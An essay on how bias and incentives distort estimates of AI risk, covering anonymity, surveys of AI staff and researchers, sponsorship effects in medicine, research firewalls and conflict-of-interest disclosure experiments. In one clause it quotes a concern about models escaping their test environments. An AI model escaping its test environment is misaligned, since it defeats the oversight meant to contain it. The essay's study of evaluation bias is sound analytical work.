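Direct questions are often better than list experiments, even when some people lie. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor compared the two methods in a 2020 analysis and found that fear or embarrassment typically shifted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points. The bias could be larger at an AI company, where a candid answer might endanger shares worth millions.

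A list experiment can also fail to protect people who agree with all five statements, because a count of five reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Researchers reduce this risk by including a statement that almost everyone rejects. The list experiment makes candour safe but, unlike the Bayesian truth serum, isn't designed to reward it, so careless answers remain a problem.

### Forecasts with and without names

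Attaching names to forecasts can make them worse. Owen Lamont studied economists who published forecasts under their own names in *Business Week*, and reported in 2002 that their forecasts moved further from the consensus as they became older and better established. Their accuracy fell as a result. Tom Stark had run a similar test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which identifies its members only by number, and found no such pattern. This suggests that the economists in *Business Week* were partly seeking attention, though the two surveys may also have attracted different people.

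Well-known people who estimate AI risk have a similar incentive to give extreme numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with LeCun's of effectively zero. Both may be sincere, but a professor who said 7% would get fewer interviews. Forecasters can also stay anonymous and still build a track record. The economists' survey identifies them by number, so researchers can score forecaster 214 for decades without learning who it is.

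Hiding respondents' answers from one another matters as well as hiding their names. Zhi Da and Xing Huang studied Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other people's estimates, relied less on their private knowledge. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate because it included less of that knowledge. In experiments that randomly restricted what users could see, independent forecasts again produced a better average. Estimize began hiding other users' estimates in 2015.

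For example, one person might estimate 30% while four others privately think 10%. If they answer separately, the average is 14%. If the person who thinks 30% speaks first, and each of the others then gives a number halfway between their own view and the average so far, the final average is about 20%. The first speaker, who at a company is often the boss, has far more influence than the others, even though nobody lied.

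### When an audience improves judgment

An audience can also make people think harder. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability, or expecting to have to justify one's views to others, encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. As in the experiments Kunda reviewed, people must learn about the audience beforehand and must not know what it wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for ways to defend what they said.

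The US Federal Reserve provides a test outside the laboratory. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. The newer members conformed more but also came better prepared and used more figures. The benefit of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity, as measured by how far members' remarks shaped later discussion. Neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates.

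Anonymity should therefore help most when people already hold an opinion and know which answer the audience wants, as Petra does when she fills in a form for her manager. Requiring names should help when people have yet to study the evidence and will have to explain their reasoning to judges whose views they can't guess. A company could get some of both benefits by having staff defend their estimates in writing to an outside panel that knows them only by number. It would have to announce the panel before staff read the test results.

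### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026). A copy of the signatory list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatories that day, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, are listed only as "Anonymous" with an employer.

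The meaning of an anonymous signature depends on the signer's employer. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed by name, so an employee there might have signed partly to please them. Someone who signed anonymously got no credit for it, so their signature is better evidence of sincere belief. At Meta the pressure was more mixed. The company's chief AI scientist signed, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta employees who agreed with the statement therefore had more reason to hide their agreement.

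Some of the people with the strongest views signed by name, including Hubinger and Coxon, who announced his resignation six weeks later.

The number of signatures is poor evidence of how common the view is. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* cites a count that divided signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn, giving 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the statement. Nobody could sign against it, so even a perfectly anonymous version would have counted only supporters.

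The signatures also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they didn't want a pause. Yet one OpenAI signatory wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. Soares complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either models that escape their test environments today or machines that later wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it because it let more people sign.

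Critics called the statement an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the signatories' companies "could just stop". Anonymous signatures do little to answer the first criticism, because employees own shares too and readers can't examine an anonymous signatory's interests.

### Surveys of company staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running an anonymous survey of employees at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, and how their companies respond. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. AIWI says it won't rank companies, which gives loyal or angry employees less reason to exaggerate.

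Since AIWI doesn't ask for names, it has to exclude outsiders in other ways. It recruits through channels that give some idea of who is responding, and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. A former employee or a well-briefed journalist could probably still pass these checks.

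Screening can also weaken the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The first phrase may mean only that AIWI records no internet addresses, but a nervous engineer could reasonably want to know before answering. She might also worry that her answers to insider questions would identify her team. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Its sample will probably contain an unusually large share of people with complaints.

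Anthropic has surveyed its own staff. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the employees who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Most of the responding employees also think AI could do at least 80% of their own job by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

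The company polled 1,334 employees from 9 to 12 August, according to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). That is about a quarter of the staff listed on LinkedIn. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, which 12% to 21% of the public chose, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left the "don't know" answers out of their percentages. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of all the adults who took the survey.

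Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly because they have had different experiences with what AI can do. This is plausible, since 59% of staff say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But employees with shares also gain if investors expect rapid progress, and Anthropic published the results ten days before its first filing for the share sale. An anonymous survey can't distinguish these explanations, because employees would answer sincerely under either one. The published findings cover AI's abilities and effects on jobs, not the chance of catastrophe.

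Anthropic could test for insincere answers cheaply by asking a randomly chosen half of its respondents to give their names. With 667 people in each half, a difference of more than about 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question would be hard to explain by chance. A list experiment with the same staff would have a margin of about 11 points. The naming test would work only if the anonymous half believed that nobody could identify them, so an outside body should run it.

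### Surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys of AI researchers include many people who own no shares in an AI company. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues and received 2,778 responses (15%). It asked for the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, in three randomly assigned versions of the question. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. A fourth question, on "extremely bad" outcomes in general, had a median of 5%.

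A University College London survey seems to contradict this. More than 4,000 researchers were asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. Karanam calls this a "clear corrective to the media hype".

But the two surveys asked different questions. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The 3% also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers, mostly by hand. Another 4% worried about aligning or controlling AI, and 1% about people losing their power to act. Combining these categories would raise the figure to about 8%.

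Differently worded questions can produce opposite headlines even within one survey. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. AI Impacts' various questions produced similar medians, but all of them asked for percentages. The public gave far lower estimates when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead.

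Low response rates make the results quite uncertain. At least half of AI Impacts' respondents, or about 7.5% of everyone it contacted, put the risk at 5% or more. In principle, the other 92.5% could all have put it lower. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think the real bias is much smaller than that. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so keen safety advocates alone can't have produced that figure.

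Some people did refuse because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which such refusals might explain 10% of non-responses, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of those people put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall only from 50% to about 46%. The University College London survey is more exposed to this problem because its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts.

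Critics also distrust the people who run the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the group has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Grace replied that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction risk. In the *FAQ*, she adds that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. This fairly answers the charge of deliberate slanting, but researchers who share their funders' fears could choose alarming questions without any pressure. Researchers who think those fears are hype could likewise choose a question that makes respondents weigh extinction against fraud and unemployment.

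The two teams could settle part of the dispute by asking the same researchers both questions, in random order, using an invitation that names neither team. They would then learn how many respondents who put the chance of extinction at 5% or more also say that something else worries them most.

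## Research funding and firewalls against the sponsor

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspected that its funders' fears had shaped its questions. Medical researchers have studied this kind of influence for decades, because different organisations often pay for trials of the same drug. The sponsorship effect is the tendency of studies to favour their sponsors more than similar studies with other funders do.

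The usual remedy is a firewall, a rule that separates those who pay for a study from those who design, run and publish it. With a firewall at Petra's company, somebody else would have chosen which hazards to test.

### The size of the effect in medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw a favourable conclusion. So if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Only four papers provided evidence on harmful side effects, and it was too imprecise to show whether funding made a difference.

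Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. Company-funded studies randomized patients and followed them up about as well as other studies did. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), found that company funding quadrupled the odds of a favourable outcome. This sounds far larger than 27%, partly because it compares odds rather than probabilities. If half of independent studies favour a product, quadrupling the odds raises the share to 80%, a 60% increase.

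The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company funding and the size of the benefit in heart trials, though only 12% of the trials lacked such funding, so it could have missed one. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, the effect was reversed. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports an average benefit of 1.99 in studies without company money and 0.73 in those with only company money. A plausible reason is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost them money. An AI company's private tests may likewise be more reliable than the ones it publishes, at least when believing an exaggerated result would hurt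 the company.

### How money reaches the findings

A sponsor can get favourable results without anyone falsifying data, for example by choosing which questions are studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if each project was sound, together they drew attention away from the industry's products.

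The sponsor can also choose a weak competitor. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Two doctors read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names hidden and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. Some trials sponsored by risperidone's competitors allowed up to 12 milligrams of risperidone a day, although studies had found that doses above 8 caused more side effects without working better. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which excluded its most effective dose. Heres and colleagues say they couldn't prove that these choices had changed the results.

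A third opportunity is deciding what counts as a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two standards used in research on Facebook. A study by its owner, Meta, reported benefits to users' well-being if the *p*-value was below 0.1, meaning that luck alone would produce so strong a result less than 10% of the time. Research with outside academics on possible harm to the 2020 American election used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but the researchers treated this as not significant because the corrected *p*-value was 0.076, which would have met the well-being study's standard. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but doing it only when looking for harm creates a bias.

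The wording of reports also matters. Heres and colleagues found some that described the sponsor's successes in detail but gave unfavourable results one sentence at the end or left them out.

### Whether companies simply fund better products

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. This tests whether sponsored studies look better because companies know their products well and pay mainly for trials of the ones that work. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that others funded.

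Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same alternative without that company's involvement. For example, in trials with ties to the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo. In trials without those ties, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to a placebo.

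The innocent explanation is partly right. Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs, and they also choose weaker competitors. But neither can explain a gap between trials of the same two drugs. A drug's maker also tends to run the early trials that win its approval, and the drug might do unusually well in those. But when Oostrom looked only at trials after approval, the effect shrank by just 15%.

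Most of the gap seems to come from which trials get published. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and this link was much weaker without a sponsor. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials went unpublished for each one in her sample, including them would remove about 90% of the gap. A milder assumption about the missing trials gives about 50%. Both figures assume that the missing trials resemble the 77 unpublished ones she found.

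Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the margin of error was wide. This seems to conflict with Heres and colleagues' suspicions about doses, but doses may matter more for antipsychotics. About three-quarters of Oostrom's data came from antidepressant trials, and the antipsychotic trials alone were too few to show a clear sponsorship effect. If selective publication is the main problem, a public register of every trial would help a great deal, but it would do much less if sponsors rig the trials.

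### Experts who thought they had been hired

Publication bias can occur even when no individual researcher is biased. Psychologists have studied expert witnesses in court to find out whether working for one side changes an expert's judgment. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most of this work uses real cases, which can show that experts favor the side that hired them but not why. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, as AI companies may hire people who already think the technology is manageable.

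In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to a side at random, so lawyers' choice of experts could not explain differences between the sides. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for assessing offenders. In return, the experts would come back weeks later to score files for what they believed was a real legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half the defence, and gave each a 15-minute talk suited to that side. All 108 experts scored the same main files for $100 each, and only four guessed that they were being deceived.

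Murrie and colleagues found that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert and compared their scores on a psychopathy checklist. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, which measurement error alone would produce less than 3% of the time.

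The experts earned the same fee whatever scores they gave, so a flat fee doesn't guarantee impartiality. But the effect was smaller on the other tool, which is more standardised and leaves less to judgment. If the same holds for AI, a sponsor would probably influence an evaluator's count of failed tests less than the evaluator's opinion of whether those failures matter.

*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that not every expert showed a bias. In follow-up surveys that Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) describe in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, the experts recognised the problem in general but often not in themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones.

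A newer experiment found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with some training, more than half of them students, to judge whether a witness's statement was credible. They told each participant, at random, that the defence, the prosecution's side or the court had hired them. Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but participants assigned to the defence put more weight on evidence against the statement than those assigned to the prosecution's side.

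Half the participants used a structured method, listing rival explanations and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. The method made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments in which asking people to consider opposing evidence or alternative scenarios had little or no effect. If better reasoning habits can't remove the bias, changing who hires the expert is a sensible alternative, though these experiments don't show that it works.

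### What a reader should do with a sponsored result

Suppose independent studies report "safe" for 80% of safe AI models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reader who starts at even odds and sees such a report should multiply the odds of safety by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives a probability of 80%. If sponsored studies report "safe" for 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, a "safe" report multiplies the odds by only 2.25, which gives a probability of 69%.

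These figures are invented, but they imply a sponsorship effect of realistic size. If half of all models are safe, sponsored studies will report "safe" 65% of the time and independent ones 50%. The ratio is 1.3, close to what Lundh and colleagues found for drugs and devices. An effect of that size makes a "safe" finding from a sponsored study weaker evidence, but still quite informative.

A finding of "unsafe" deserves more weight when it comes from sponsored research than from independent research. An independent report of "unsafe" would lower the probability of safety from 50% to 20%, and a sponsored one to about 14%.

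Selective publication can do more damage than bias within each study. Suppose a company commissions four studies, each as accurate as an independent one (80%), and publishes a single "safe" result if it gets any. A safe model will almost always produce one, but so will 59% of unsafe models, since 1 − 0.8⁴ is 0.59. The published result should therefore raise a reader's probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 63%. If the reader learned that the other three results were all "unsafe", that probability would fall to about 6%. Readers of a sponsored study therefore most need to know how many others the sponsor ran.

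Nobody knows the corresponding rates for AI companies, so a reader can't calculate the right discount. The simpler advice for medicine in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) is to rely mainly on reviews whose authors have no financial conflicts and to read the others sceptically. That advice is harder to follow for AI, because the companies often hold the only data.

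### Separating the money from the study

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo 2021) argues that "funding is rarely just funding". Drug companies usually design the trials they pay for, analyse the data and draft the articles. They spend between 70% and 75% of their trial funding on contract research firms instead of grants to independent researchers. The medical figures therefore mostly measure what happens when a sponsor controls the study. A grant that gives the sponsor no such control may cause less bias, which is a reason to think firewalls could work.

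| Firewall | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several sponsors pay into a pooled fund, and outsiders choose the projects | One company picking convenient questions or researchers | Sponsors may share an interest |
| Researchers may publish without the sponsor's approval | Burying or softening bad results | The sponsor can choose agreeable researchers |
| Researchers get the raw data | Selective reporting by the sponsor | The sponsor may have decided what to record |

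A sponsor can undermine the other protections by choosing researchers whose views already suit it. Suppose ten researchers honestly estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 31%, an average of 10%. A company that funds the three least worried will get an average of 2%, and a donor who funds the three most worried will get 22%, without anyone vetoing or altering a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". They describe a case in heart research, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders in the field.

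A compulsory levy makes it harder for sponsors to choose which research they fund. Drug companies in Italy must pay the national medicines agency 5% of what they spend on promotion, and part of the money goes to independent research. A company that dislikes a result can't withdraw its share.

The best-known research funder with this kind of firewall is the Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980 to study air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and another, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit its funders.

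The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, when industry groups attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. They demanded the underlying data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The institute picked an outside team and arranged access for it. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which was unwelcome news for the carmakers that supplied half of the institute's budget. But ordinary academic research had already produced those findings, so the firewall mainly made them harder to dismiss.

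Pooled funding is a much weaker safeguard without outside control. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen jointly funded a German research group that commissioned an experiment in 2014 in which monkeys breathed diesel exhaust from a Volkswagen Beetle. The car had software that reduced its emissions in laboratory tests.

No study appears to have compared the Health Effects Institute's findings with those of similar research funded in other ways, so the Institute's effect on accuracy is unknown. Evidence on mixed funding is also thin. In the statin studies, the average benefit was 0.67 when companies shared the cost with other funders, almost the same as when they paid alone. Adding public money may therefore achieve little if the sponsor keeps control.

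Research on soft drinks, juice and milk is more encouraging. Katan (2007) reports in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that none of 16 intervention studies funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of 19 with mixed funding or no industry money. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But these figures combine mixed and independent funding, so they can't show whether sharing the cost was enough to reduce the sponsorship effect. The best evidence that a rule can reduce it still concerns registration. Oostrom found a smaller effect after registration was introduced, although other publishing rules changed around the same time.

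### Company money and company data in AI

Technology companies often control the evidence as well as the money. The independent observer of Meta's study of the 2020 election called the company's arrangement with academics "independence by permission". The academics could choose their own colleagues, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and they needed Meta's approval for every experimental design.

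The team registered its analyses in advance, but one of the resulting papers disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms around the election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. A kinder explanation is that Meta had good reason to restrain harmful content during an election, whether or not anyone was studying it. Either way, the study measured Meta's platforms under unusually strict controls on harmful content, and reviewers of the first papers didn't know this.

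Access to data doesn't help much if nobody can check the data. Meta gave researchers another dataset after a delay of almost two years. They had already written several papers when they learned that it omitted nearly half of the users whose politics Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. They oppose a complete separation between companies and academics, because outsiders would then lose data they can't get elsewhere. They propose that journals require independent ethics approval for company experiments, perhaps with registration, which would also help show how many studies are never published.

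The same problem is probably worse for advanced AI. Outsiders can question a released model as often as they like, but they can't study an unreleased one or see failed safety tests unless the company lets them.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of those published from 2018 to 2022, 10% acknowledged company funding. This is a minimum, because it counts only funding that a database found in the papers' acknowledgements. About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those that named no funder. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

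Company-funded papers could be cited more because companies fund better work, supply more computing power or promote their papers harder. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Neither result shows whether company money made the papers' conclusions more favourable to the companies.

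Companies also pay for outside safety research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a pooled fund of more than $10 million. Pooling stops any one company from steering all the grants, but these companies share an interest in avoiding costly rules. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, is closer to the Health Effects Institute's model because a government body leads it and both public and private funders contribute. But it pays mainly for methods of keeping AI under control, so it won't do much to settle how dangerous AI is.

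### Whether anyone has measured the effect on AI risk

Nobody appears to have measured whether sponsorship affects findings about AI risk. Evidence from medical research makes an effect likely, but it could differ from the one in medicine in size and, in some cases, even in direction.

Oostrom could compare drug trials because they tested the same drugs on similar patients with the same measures of success. Studies of AI risk are hard to compare this way because safety researchers often invent a new test for each paper, and the models change every few months. Researchers making the comparison also need to know who paid for each study. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding.

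Murrie and colleagues' experiment would be easier to copy. Researchers could give 108 AI evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, randomly tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a safety charity had, and compare how dangerous they rate the model. Paying each evaluator $400 would cost about $43,000. The experiment would measure how much an employer sways individual judgment. It wouldn't measure the effect of a sponsor choosing the questions or withholding the results, which may be larger.

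### A few donors with similar views

Organisations that warn about AI usually don't depend on selling it, but many depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research for years. A researcher who found that the danger was small might struggle to replace that money. Even if the foundation never punished such a finding, it could produce a sponsorship effect by funding people who were already worried. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, for example, the freedom to publish an unwelcome result couldn't correct for the foundation's role in choosing participants.

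Philanthropic money isn't fully separate from company money either. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's funds, was an early investor in Anthropic. As Anthropic's employees sell their shares and start donating, more safety research will depend on people who made their money from the company being studied. Those donors may fear AI and still be reluctant to pay for a study that could damage their former colleagues.

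A donor could reduce both problems by giving part of the budget to a committee whose members disagree about the danger, and committing the money for five years or more. The committee could then fund a sceptic and a worried researcher to study the same question, and neither would need to please the donor to keep their funding the next year. The donor would have to pay for some research it expects to be wrong.

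## Disclosure of conflicts of interest

Few donors will pay for research they expect to be wrong, and few companies will give up control of the research they fund. Disclosure requires much less of them, because a sponsor can keep funding a researcher as long as the audience knows about it.

Supporters of disclosure hope that researchers who have to declare an interest will take more care or turn the money down, and that readers who know about the interest will correct for the bias. But readers can do this only if they can judge how much the interest influenced the researcher, and if disclosure doesn't create new bias.

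### Guessing the value of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both hopes on 147 students. Cain gives the full figures in a dissertation with the same title. Some students guessed the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The other students acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew the range of values, and sent the guessers a suggested figure.

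One group of advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The other two groups earned more when it was too high, with a maximum of $5.50 a jar. For one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed how the adviser earned money.

| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
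|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advised amount by $4.00. Guessers who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance, and their errors grew by 30%.

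The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this. Individual guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 261 people and local house prices, which people judged more accurately than the jars. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

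### Why disclosure backfired

Cain gives two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The first is strategic, since an adviser who expects listeners to subtract $4 from the advice can add $4 beforehand. The second is moral licensing, the feeling that it is fair to mislead people who have been warned. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), which combines 115 experiments on whether people behave worse after behaving well, found the effect mainly when others were watching. A disclosure always has an audience, so this result gives some support to the moral licensing explanation.

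The same could happen to Petra. If she has to declare her shares beside her estimate, she may write 0.5% instead of 1% with a clear conscience, because she feels that readers can make their own correction.

Listeners corrected too little partly because of anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Cain and Moore gave 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low for facts such as the population of the United States, then asked for their estimates. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low, but the warnings made no detectable difference. A reader who has seen Petra's 1% may likewise find 20% extreme, even after learning about her shares.

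The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on listeners. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records one successful replication of the 2011 house-price study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. Sunita Sah, who ran the replication, again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but she found little or no effect on listeners' guesses. Listeners did earn less with disclosure when she combined both studies.

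### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose how they earned their money, a choice the advisers in the coin experiment didn't have. The advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled, and advised people who could see only nine of the dots. In a first experiment without that choice, disclosure again made the advice more biased. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 29 dots without disclosure and 92 with it.

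In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share who accepted the conflict fell from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was voluntary, 23% accepted it, probably because advisers knew that the listener would notice if they stayed silent.

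This is the best evidence that disclosure can make judgments more accurate, but advisers who refused the conflict in the second experiment earned only about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted, while Petra would have to give up $3 million. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) adds that people are more likely to refuse a conflict if they know, when deciding, that they will have to declare it. Petra received her shares years ago, so this finding probably applies best to an academic or outside evaluator who is deciding whether to take a consulting fee from an AI company.

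### Lies and sincere bias

Some experiments have found that disclosure helps even when advisers can't refuse the conflict. Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unusually easy to detect, because advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and any advice outside it was a lie. Cain has a stake in defending the earlier result, but the distinction is a good one, since a doctor who takes a drug company's money and prescribes its drug usually believes in the drug and so isn't lying.

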